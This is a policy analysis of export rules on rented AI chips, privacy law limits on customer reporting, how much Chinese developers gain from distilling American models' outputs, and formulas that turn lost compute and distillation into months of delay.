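Suppose a German operator wants to buy 2,000 B200 chips from an American server maker. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Dutch subsidiary of Moonshot and the rest to a French carmaker and a Dutch startup. The November 2026 rule requires the server maker to ask about the operator's customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls a customer.

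The operator can report that a Beijing company owns the Moonshot subsidiary without revealing personal data. Its contract with the subsidiary may forbid reporting this, so the operator should ask for permission before signing. The subsidiary's 1,000 chips would be about three times the number that triggers a license requirement, so the server maker would need a license before shipping them.

The startup is harder to assess. Suppose one of its founders is a Chinese citizen who lives in Amsterdam. The question described in the rule is whether the startup has owners in restricted countries, whatever their nationality. If no one in those countries owns or controls any part of the startup, the operator can say so without naming the founder. If the server maker demands passports for every owner, the operator should ask why it needs them, because the GDPR allows companies to collect only the personal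 data their purpose requires.

The operator also has to verify the answer. It can check company registers, but a 2022 ruling by the EU's highest court ended general public access to registers of individual beneficial owners, so the operator may have to rely on documents from the startup. It would keep the documents in Germany and send the server maker a signed summary of what it checked and found.

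BIS could ask the server maker for that summary. If BIS instead ordered the German operator to hand over the founder's documents, Article 48 would let the operator refuse to treat the order as binding. But the operator could still lose its supply of chips if it refused, because BIS may then presume that the server maker knows of a prohibited use.

BIS would probably get more cooperation if it accepted the summary and asked German authorities to inspect the documents where it had doubts. BIS already relies on recipients for some checks. For certain licensed chip exports to China, its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

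### Ways to reveal less

How much detail an estimate needs depends on its purpose. Annual totals can show whether Chinese companies are renting more chips, but finding out whether they used those chips to train a particular model requires records from individual customers.

| Design | What it protects | What the estimate loses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate totals | Individual customers | The link between a customer and a model |
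| Independent auditor | Prompts and trade secrets | Outsiders' ability to repeat the analysis |
| Tiered access | Customers who raise no suspicion | A representative sample of detailed records |
| Cryptographic proofs | Code, data and model weights | Anything the proof was not designed to show |

Aggregate reporting has a precedent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis already requires American companies to report their sales of services abroad, including cloud services, by country. It is allowed to use individual companies' answers only for statistics. But its surveys record the buyer's country, so they would also have to record the country of the buyer's ultimate parent to count Apex as Chinese. Totals that combine many customers are less likely to count as customer records under the SCA, although courts have not settled this.

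Totals can still reveal how much compute a single company rents when there are few customers. The Chinese rentals that reporters have identified would come to about 98,000 Blackwell chips if operators completed every plan. A breakdown by host country would show INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Indonesia, because it is the only customer counted there. Even with a single worldwide total, ByteDance could subtract its own 36,000 chips and learn that the others had about 62,000. Alibaba's planned 44,280 would make up 72 percent of those. The government could round or delay the figures to protect the companies, but that would make it harder for outsiders to match a change in compute to a model release.

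Chips could also be counted twice if Megaspeed reports renting them to Apex and Apex reports renting them to someone else. The government could prevent this by giving each customer or cluster a code and counting it once. The code would have to stay the same across providers, but that would also make the customer easier to identify.

An independent auditor could examine detailed records without passing them to the government. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider share records with private parties, but sharing customers' prompts with the auditor would normally require the customers' consent or another exception. The advocacy group ARI warns that private companies can collect data and sell them to agencies that would have needed legal process to obtain them directly. A contract or law would have to forbid the auditor from selling data to agencies. If the government directed the auditor's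 searches, a court might treat the auditor as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment.

Tiered access would give auditors totals for all customers and let them examine a customer more closely only when they had grounds to do so. This approach is sensible for enforcement but would distort an estimate of dependence. If auditors examined prompts only from suspected distillers, they would learn little about Chinese companies that used American models for ordinary programming. Auditors could correct for this by examining a small random sample of identified Chinese customers who had agreed to it in their contracts. The sample could still be biased if customers who refused differed from those who agreed.

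Some checks don't require customer data. For example, when auditors test a developer by running disguised distillation campaigns, they write the prompts themselves, so they can consent to the developer disclosing them.

Heim and Egan described a cryptographic "proof of training", which could confirm how a customer used its compute without giving the provider access to more than the total. In 2023, they called the equivalent for running models "yet-to-be-explored". Such proofs depend on the customer's cooperation, and a Chinese developer has little reason to prove that it trained its best model on American chips. A provider could require the proof as a condition of service, but a customer that could use another supplier might leave.

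Allison and Triolo proposed that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information under agreed rules. A new EU law requiring such reports could provide the legal ground there that an American rule cannot. But the governments receiving the reports would have different interests. China would be unlikely to share what Tencent reported to it, even if Japan were willing to share information about Tencent's usage with Washington. If data center operators reported instead, host governments could supply figures that do not depend on Beijing, provided the operators had identified their customers correctly.

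## How much American model outputs add to a Chinese model

Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges in September. How much a Chinese model gained from them depends on the stage of training at which its developer used the answers and on how good a substitute the developer could have found.

### How answers become training data

When Google researchers developed distillation in 2015, the student copied the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a 60 percent chance of coming next and another word 30 percent, the student learns to reproduce both numbers. American APIs do not give customers enough information to do this, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* explains, so a Chinese laboratory can copy only the text. It shows the student a question and the teacher's answer, and adjusts the student to make each token of that answer more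 likely. Formally, the student minimizes

L = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens),

summed over the tokens of the answer. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

Worked answers are the simplest material for distillation. A reasoning trace also shows how the teacher model reached the answer, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, writes that answers without traces would be very hard to train on. An agent transcript records a longer task, such as repairing a program, including the files the teacher opened, the commands it ran and the errors it corrected. In February, Interconnects rated Claude Opus 4.6 the best model for such work, which made it an unusually valuable teacher, but expected its lead to shrink within months.

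A teacher model can also grade the student model's own attempts, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek, and training then favors the attempts with high scores. Lambert doubts that this grading improves the student much, because model-written grades are messy and a laboratory could not afford to have a top American model score every attempt.

Developers can avoid the grader altogether if a program can check the result, for example when code has to pass a test. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In GRPO, a version that DeepSeek introduced, the student makes a group of attempts at one task, and attempt i receives the score

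Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r,

where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the student learns nothing from the task.

A teacher's answers are most useful for getting past this obstacle. Suppose a student solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 percent. If fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81 percent, and the student can then improve through its own practice. A developer without a teacher could generate thousands of attempts and train on the rare successes. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says this works but wastes some compute. In the example, the developer would need 1,000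 attempts per success instead of ten.

According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by outsiders, Moonshot appears to have fine-tuned its Kimi K3 model, trained nine specialist versions with reinforcement learning, and then had one model learn from those specialists. Since the specialists were Moonshot's own, answers from American models would have mattered mainly in the initial fine-tuning.

### From exchanges to tokens

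Dataset sizes are usually given in tokens, but neither Anthropic nor the American government has published token counts for individual campaigns. At 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February come to 16 to 160 billion tokens. The September count, rounded up to 200 million exchanges, comes to 200 billion to 2 trillion.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples for DeepSeek's R1 | 4–6 billion |
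| Fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, an American open model | 20 billion |
| 16 million exchanges | 16–160 billion |
| 200 million exchanges | 0.2–2 trillion |
| Pretraining text for DeepSeek V3 | 14.8 trillion |
| Training text for Kimi K2.5, inferred from compute | About 30 trillion |

The figure for Kimi K2.5 comes from a standard rule that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so Epoch AI's estimate of its compute implies

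5.8 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.0 × 10¹³ tokens.

Even 2 trillion tokens would be only about 7 percent of that. But the February exchanges alone were ample for fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) multiplies R1's 800,000 examples by about 5,000 tokens each to get 4 billion tokens, and another Epoch AI estimate is 6.4 billion. Interconnects describes ten times Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, or 200 billion tokens, as a reasonable amount to use.

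The laboratories probably collected less new text than the larger totals suggest. Coding agents often resend the whole conversation with each request. If a job takes 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests contain a total of 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1.275 million tokens, but only 50,000 of them are new. Laboratories also discard poor answers and duplicates. A company that collected 160 billion tokens might therefore have trained on a few billion, still comparable to R1's whole set.

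Interconnects judged that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported in February would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4 model. At 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange, they amount to at most 1.5 billion tokens. The September report attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days, or 12 to 121 billion tokens. That would be enough to matter if DeepSeek trained on most of those tokens, but Anthropic says DeepSeek was also passing its own customers' requests to Claude.

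### What happens when a student gets a stronger teacher

DeepSeek itself ran one of the clearest comparisons for its January 2025 R1 paper. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The scores are percentages on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader mathematics test (MATH) and science questions (GPQA).

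| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on R1's examples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on R1's examples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Training on R1's examples raised the student model's score by almost 26 points on the hardest mathematics test but by less than 3 on MATH, where it already did well without them. The smaller student models kept much less of R1's ability in science. Epoch AI says the students were trained on R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. An API customer could therefore do the same with any model whose reasoning it managed to collect.

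Epoch AI compared these students with models that had more pretraining. Without a teacher, a model would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match their GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that across a broad range of skills distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold, but by less than tenfold. It bases this partly on Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

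A stronger teacher model can help a student more, but does not always. In *ForkLeft* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student gained an average of 1.50 percentage points from a teacher of its own size and 3.22 from a stronger teacher with 30 billion parameters. The students were diffusion models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right as Claude and Kimi do. *Strong Teacher Not Needed* (2026) tested distillation during pretraining and found that weaker teachers could improve stronger students, and that making a teacher stronger sometimes made its student worse.

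The student's size also seems to matter. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well different teachers' signals point a student toward correct answers. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the signal from correct solutions in its own style was two to three times as well aligned as the signal from outside teachers. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an outside teacher with 8 billion did best on one of the two tests. The smallest student probably could not follow reasoning so different from its own.

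Lambert reports that the open developers behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, a collection of reasoning examples, struggled to switch to the strongest available teacher models, and that training on a smaller model's outputs often worked better. If this also holds for Chinese laboratories, buying answers from the best American model does not guarantee an improvement, and part of a laboratory's contribution is working out which answers help.

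Distilled models tend to do worse on questions that require remembering many facts, as OpenAI's "mini" models do. The White House's April memorandum said that models built through unauthorized distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this as a general rule and points to the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. UK AISI found the later GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best American models at hacking, so any advantage was probably limited to particular tasks. A model can still overtake one that helped train it. Interconnects notes that Claude Sonnet, which was trained with help from unfinished versions of the larger Claude Opus, was once ahead of Opus.

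All these results come from models much smaller than the Chinese flagships or from developers who controlled both teacher and student. The largest Qwen student had 32 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. R1 was also far ahead of its students at reasoning, whereas Moonshot's models are only months behind Claude and so should have less to learn from it on most tasks. Only Moonshot could settle the question, by training a Kimi model twice, with and without answers from American models.

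### Looking for traces in the finished model

Users have often noticed Chinese models calling themselves Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text, because names and phrases that recur in that text also recur in the answers of the model trained on it. But a model can also learn the name from the web. Beren says reasoning traces are now "plastered all over the internet", and doubts that even Microsoft, which set out to train a recent model without them, managed to remove them all.

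A more systematic test identifies the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then groups models with similar vocabulary in a family tree. Epoch AI says these trees could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. It was unsure how much weight to give this, since it had heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

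Epoch AI gives no error rate for the method. To measure one, analysts would need models whose developers have disclosed which other models' outputs they used in training. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. A reliable method should detect Kimi in Inkling but not in similar models trained on outputs from other models. With enough such cases, analysts could calculate how often the method misses a source model and how often it wrongly detects one.

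American developers could also plant a signal whose error rate they know in advance. For example, Anthropic could draw up 200 pairs of equally good phrasings and pick one from each pair at random to use in answers to suspicious accounts. A model that had never trained on those answers should prefer Anthropic's choice in about 100 pairs. If a new Chinese model preferred it in 130, the probability of getting at least that many matches by chance would be less than 1 in 50,000. Ordinary web text would not produce this match, although resold or republished conversations from those accounts could. A laboratory could weaken the signal by having another model reword the answers before training on them.

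A positive result would prove only that the answers had entered the training data. The model might have picked up Claude's phrasing from a small batch of examples that did little to improve its coding.

### What Chinese documents reveal

The documents Reuters reviewed for its November 2026 article in The Straits Times show more clearly how developers use the answers. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such work.

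A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction of American model outputs as getting repeated use from one expensive query. Once the American model has solved a hard problem, the Chinese team can keep the solution and use it to train every later model. A laboratory that lost access to American models would therefore keep what it had already collected, although that material becomes less valuable as frontier models improve.

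Chinese government policy encourages distillation in general. Eight agencies published a manufacturing plan in January that supports it for industrial uses, but the documents contain no instruction to distill American models. A factory could use a Chinese model such as Qwen instead.

The documents do not show that distillation produced China's best models. In the papers the article describes, mostly small models were trained on outputs from GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, which were all old by 2026. The article reports no measured gains from this training. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

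### How large the contribution is

American officials make the strongest claims. One told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them offered a measurement. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy and accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. If that is accurate, Moonshot made a sustained effort, though it may also have tried so many models because it could not predict which would be good to distill.

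Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee on China in April that distillation lets Chinese companies create near-frontier models "without costly innovation". The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, calls the technique essential to the rise of Chinese models. It argues that the most valuable ability to distill is step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive to build and the one in which American laboratories lead most clearly. The Qwen experiment supports this for hard mathematics. But the Chinese papers, like Reuters' documents, describe how researchers distill and don't show how capable the leading models would have been without distillation.

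Some supporters of sanctions are more cautious about the size of the effect. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for the government to put the laboratories on its export blacklist, but acknowledge that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed".

The scale of the campaigns is weaker evidence of their value than it seems. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 160 billion tokens would cost $1.6 million, and two trillion would cost $20 million, about as much as renting the compute for one training run of Kimi K2.5. Companies that spend this much must expect some benefit, but they would spend it even for a modest improvement.

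Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave the Senate a more limited assessment in April. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) divides a model's inputs into algorithms, data and hardware, and places distillation mainly under data. Distillation can help a company speed up or skip some phases of development, but it cannot copy a whole model. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely, and she considers several other factors at least as important. She relied on public information and testified before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns of the summer.

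Beren, who works at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese progress would not suffer much without American models' outputs, because China has plenty of experts who could write the kind of worked solutions that Western developers buy from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts that a Chinese data industry would meet the demand, and that independent laboratories would be hurt more than large technology companies. Beren adds that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without starting from worked examples. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Beren has an interest in defending the practice, but the R1 result is evidence regardless of that interest.

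The result shows that a model can learn basic reasoning without a teacher. It shows less about difficult new fields, where a student may almost never succeed by itself. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A laboratory could start by collecting solutions from one of them, then improve its own model with reinforcement learning. He believes distillation's share of final performance is falling as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have affected Kimi K3, which contradicts the three agencies' account.

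Chinese developers have published technical work that they could not have copied from American models' answers. DeepSeek published GRPO, a training method, and MLA, a design that reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Moonshot released components of Kimi K3's attention system and described how it extended the length of text the model can handle from 8,000 tokens to 1 million in four stages. Other developers can use and test these methods, so the methods are better evidence of skill than Moonshot's denial that it distilled. But they do not rule out distillation, because a company can design its own architecture and still fine-tune the model on Claude's answers.

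The evidence suggests that American model outputs contribute substantially to parts of Chinese post-training but are secondary overall. They probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of compute and expert labor on coding agents and difficult reasoning, where the American lead was greatest. They probably added less to skills that Chinese models already had, and little to architecture or the engineering of large training runs. The effect may be larger for some laboratories. Reuters reported that better American safeguards contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, but the report rests on a single source. The published evidence falls well short of showing that distillation is the main reason for China's progress.

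## Turning customer records into an estimate of dependence

To estimate dependence from customer records, an analyst has to convert chip-hours and tokens into months of delay. The analyst can do this for rented compute with a short formula.

### From lost compute to months of delay

Let s be the share of its training compute that a developer would lose, and f the fraction of this loss that it could replace. The developer keeps

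r = 1 − s(1 − f)

of the compute it had before. If its compute grows g-fold every year, it regains its old level after D years, when r × gᴰ = 1. Solving for D gives

D = ln(1 / (1 − s(1 − f))) / ln g.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer rents 60 percent of its training compute abroad and its compute triples every year. If it loses all the rented chips and replaces none, it keeps 40 percent of its compute, and the delay is ln(1/0.4) / ln 3 = 0.83 years, or 10 months. If it replaces half the loss, it keeps 70 percent and the delay falls to about 4 months. The table gives the delay in months for other hypothetical values.

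| Loss | Compute doubles yearly | Compute triples | Compute quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, half replaced | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 60%, none replaced | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 90%, none replaced | 40 | 25 | 20 |

The formula assumes that the developer keeps growing at its old rate, which is doubtful for a company that grew by renting compute. If the loss also slowed its growth from threefold to twofold a year, a model planned for today's level of compute would arrive 16 months late, and one planned for next year's level would arrive 23 months late. The lag would keep growing, so it could not be given as a single number of months.

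### What the formula leaves out

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. If their efficiency improves a-fold a year, the denominator becomes ln(g × a). With a = 3, the 10-month delay in the example shrinks to 5 months. Estimates of a are very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the measured progress may come from better data. If Chinese developers get some of that data from American models, losing access to those models would lower a.

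The closest published estimate implies very fast progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress calculation that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. On past trends, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Putting these numbers into the formula, ln 16 / ln(g × a) = 13/12 years, makes g × a about 13. At that rate, losing 60 percent of its compute would delay a developer by only about 4 months, or less than 2 if it replaced half of what it lost. The assumed rate of progress therefore affects the answer as much as anything in the customer records.

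The formula also treats training compute as a single block. Suppose a developer uses 20 percent of its compute for its final training run, 50 percent for experiments and 30 percent for serving users. After losing 60 percent of the total, it could still complete the final run and release its flagship model on time. But it would have a quarter of its former compute for everything else, so users would get slower service and the developer could run fewer experiments for its next model. Shortages have affected service before. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Moonshot had admitted Kimi K2 was slow days after its launch, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid the same problem.

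Finally, compute and distilled data affect each other's value. Suppose training on American models' answers makes a developer's compute four times as productive with its rented chips but only twice as productive without them, because the developer could then train on fewer answers. With g × a = 13 and 60 percent of its compute rented, losing the answers alone would delay the developer by 6.5 months and losing the chips alone by 7.5 months. Losing both would delay it by about 11 months, not 14, because the delay from losing the chips already includes the loss of some answers. But CNAS describes foreign chips and distillation as ways of overcoming the same compute shortage. If a developer can use one to make up for losing the other, losing both would delay it by more than the sum of the separate delays.

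### Which records supply which numbers

| Quantity | Customer record that helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Providers' bills, sorted by the customer's ultimate parent | Rentals through undetected shell companies |
| Total compute, needed to calculate s | None | Domestic, imported and smuggled chips |
| Replacement, f | Bills from other foreign providers | Domestic chips and the ability to adapt |
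| Growth, g | Several years of bills | Growth in chips the developer owns |
| Efficiency gains, a | None | Nearly everything |
| Gain from distillation | API logs, which give the number of tokens | What the student model learned from them |

Even perfect billing records would give only the numerator of s, the rented share of a developer's compute. The denominator is the developer's total compute, most of which may be in China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that even a modest share of US cloud compute could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. If rented compute adds 0.6 to every 1 unit of owned compute, s is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent. Losing that share without replacing it would cause a delay of about 5 months if compute triples every year and efficiency stays the same, or about 2 months at the faster rate implied by the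 Institute for Progress.

That figure is a national average and includes compute for serving users. Moonshot's share is probably much higher, because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a source quoted by The Business Times.

Counting smuggled chips as owned compute would lower the rented share. Epoch AI compiled allegations of diverted or missing chips and found that they total the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, a quarter of what it estimates China had legally imported or produced. If owned compute in the example were a quarter larger, the rented share would fall from 37.5 to 32 percent. This is a modest correction for the country as a whole, but it could completely change the estimate for a single developer that trained mainly on smuggled chips.

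Outsiders can check China's total compute by estimating it in two ways. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips China obtained through each channel, while a companion article estimates how much compute Chinese models would need for training and serving. A large difference between the two would suggest that one method missed something, but neither gives a total for Moonshot or Z.ai.

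Some American inputs appear in neither cloud bills nor API logs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. ChinaTalk adds that sellers often offer datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning at much lower prices some months after the leading laboratories bought them. A Chinese developer that lost access to Claude could buy more of this material, which would raise f for distillation but leave the developer dependent on an American input.

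### Correcting for undetected use

If a model developer knows what fraction of distillation its investigators catch, it can estimate the total by dividing the detected amount by that fraction. Suppose auditors run 20 disguised test campaigns and the developer finds 8 of them. If it has also detected 100 billion tokens of real distillation, a 40 percent detection rate puts the total at 250 billion. But with only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent, so the total could be between about 156 billion and 524 billion tokens.

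More tests would narrow this range, but the corrected total would still be too low if DeepSeek hid its requests better than the auditors hid theirs. The correction also magnifies false alarms. If 20 billion of the 100 billion tokens came from innocent customers, dividing by 40 percent would count them as 50 billion tokens of distillation.

Two developers could instead compare their lists, as ecologists compare catches to estimate a fish population. The ecologists mark and release the fish from one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. Suppose Anthropic finds 60 reseller networks that serve Chinese laboratories, OpenAI finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The lists name 80 different networks, so about 20 are on neither list.

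This method works only if the companies search independently, but they exchange tips. If OpenAI found 10 of the 30 shared networks only because Anthropic told it about them, the calculation should be 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. Sharing tips therefore makes the estimated number of undetected networks too low.

The estimate can also be too high when resellers specialize. Suppose 40 networks sell both companies' models, 40 sell only Claude and 40 sell only OpenAI's models. If each company finds half of the networks it could find, each list has 40 names, with 10 in common. The formula gives 160 networks, although there are only 120. The formula also doesn't measure traffic, and one large network may carry more than all the others combined.

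When nobody knows the detection rate, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a corrected total. Suppose Chinese companies own 1.2 million chips, and cloud providers can identify 200,000 more that these companies rent but cannot tell who uses another 300,000. The rented share is then between 14 percent (200,000/1.4 million) and 29 percent (500,000/1.7 million). If compute triples every year, with no efficiency gains and no replacement, losing the rented chips would cause a delay of 1.7 to 3.8 months.

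The true figure can still fall outside this range. If a provider mistakes a Chinese shell company for a Singaporean customer, the chips that company uses are left out of both bounds, and the upper bound is too low. Wrongly identifying a customer as Chinese makes the lower bound too high. Epoch AI's total for smuggled chips, which it calls "neither a ceiling nor a floor", has the same problem. Courts have not confirmed most of the allegations behind that total, and other smuggling may never have come to light.

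### How enforcement changes the records

Chinese developers adapt when American companies and agencies start looking for them. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because it had become harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A fall in the distillation that Anthropic counts may therefore mean only that Moonshot has switched to other American companies' models.

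Token counts can also fall faster than the value of the answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic has begun charging for requests that Claude recognizes as distillation and refuses. A laboratory that has to pay for refused requests has good reason to send fewer and choose them more carefully.

Chip records have a similar weakness. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring export permits. Fewer servers may have reached China, or traders may have sent them through other countries. Developers may also have rented the servers in Malaysia instead of importing them, in which case recorded rentals would rise as recorded imports fell.

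An estimate of dependence also has to consider why a customer stopped collecting a model's answers, which API logs don't show. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two explanations from the press. One is that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, and the other is that Zhang thought a company that copied Claude would struggle to surpass it. ByteDance may still need the answers if the first explanation is right, but it may have decided that it can do without them if the second is.

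Comparing developers that rely on rented chips to different degrees can help. If the time between releases grew by six months for Moonshot and two for DeepSeek, the extra four months might be due to Moonshot's greater reliance on rented chips. But DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. If that also delayed its releases, the comparison would understate the effect on Moonshot.

### The test that began in November

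Reuters reported the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot on 26 November 2026, a week after the rule on remote access took effect. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 had missed its planned November release. Only one of them cited safeguards against distillation as a partial cause. The same person said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule is unlikely to have caused the missed November date. It had been in force for only a week, and existing data centers have until February to get licenses, although some may have turned Chinese customers away early. Z.ai was still hoping to finish training by the end of the year, so the November target may have been unrealistic from the start. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and a run of that size can go wrong for purely technical reasons.

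Moonshot's delay is a forecast. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At its usual pace, K4 would appear in January 2027. Reuters' source estimated that it could slip to about mid-2027, a delay of roughly six months.

The formula can also estimate the loss of compute from the length of a delay. If compute triples every year and efficiency stays the same, a six-month delay means Moonshot would lose 42 percent of its training compute after replacements. At the faster rate of progress implied by the Institute for Progress, the loss would be 72 percent. Both figures are believable for a company that prefers overseas providers, so the forecast is consistent with heavy dependence on rented chips but doesn't show exactly how heavy. A second source said safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot, so the mid-2027 date may partly reflect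 this.

The sources may have had reason to exaggerate, because blaming US restrictions for a late model looks better than admitting to a failed training run. But Reuters' sources described problems at two competing companies, and The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which is consistent with what they said. The restrictions are probably causing real difficulties, but the predicted length of the delays is much less certain.

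A lack of money may also be delaying Moonshot. Chan told the House committee in April that both export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese startups' access to compute. If Moonshot cannot afford the higher prices that European operators charge, both the rule and limited funding contribute to its delay.

Moonshot was also still releasing models. Tom's Hardware listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model on 27 November, four months after K3. If K3.1 Pro counts as a major release, there was no slowdown. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 presents the same classification problem. Independent tests of that model would be a better guide to Z.ai's loss than the release date of GLM-5.5.

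Such tests would have to detect a change larger than the usual variation. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months, so a 10-month gap in mid-2027 would not be unusual. Evaluators also disagree about the recent trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted in May that CAISI saw the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding fairly steady.

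The usual measure will also react slowly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that analysts normally ask how long ago the American frontier reached the level Chinese models have now. A loss of compute first affects how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier, which nobody can observe until they get there. Evaluators will learn almost nothing about the rule from models that Moonshot trained before November.

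Little new evidence had appeared by early December. VOA's article of 3 December still relied on Reuters for both delays. It added that BIS guidance issued two days earlier had confirmed the February deadline for existing operators. If BIS approves many of the operators' requests, Moonshot will keep some of its overseas compute, whereas its forecast assumes it will lose all of it.

### How long the loss of distillation might set developers back

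ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation contributes about 6.5 months, half of the 13-month lead it would expect from compute alone. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This agrees with the formula, since 6.5 months at that rate of progress corresponds to a fourfold difference in compute.

Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the current gap at three to six months, so doubling would add nearly as much again. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that DeepSeek's researchers expected their lag of three to six months to grow to nine, but does not say where this information came from.

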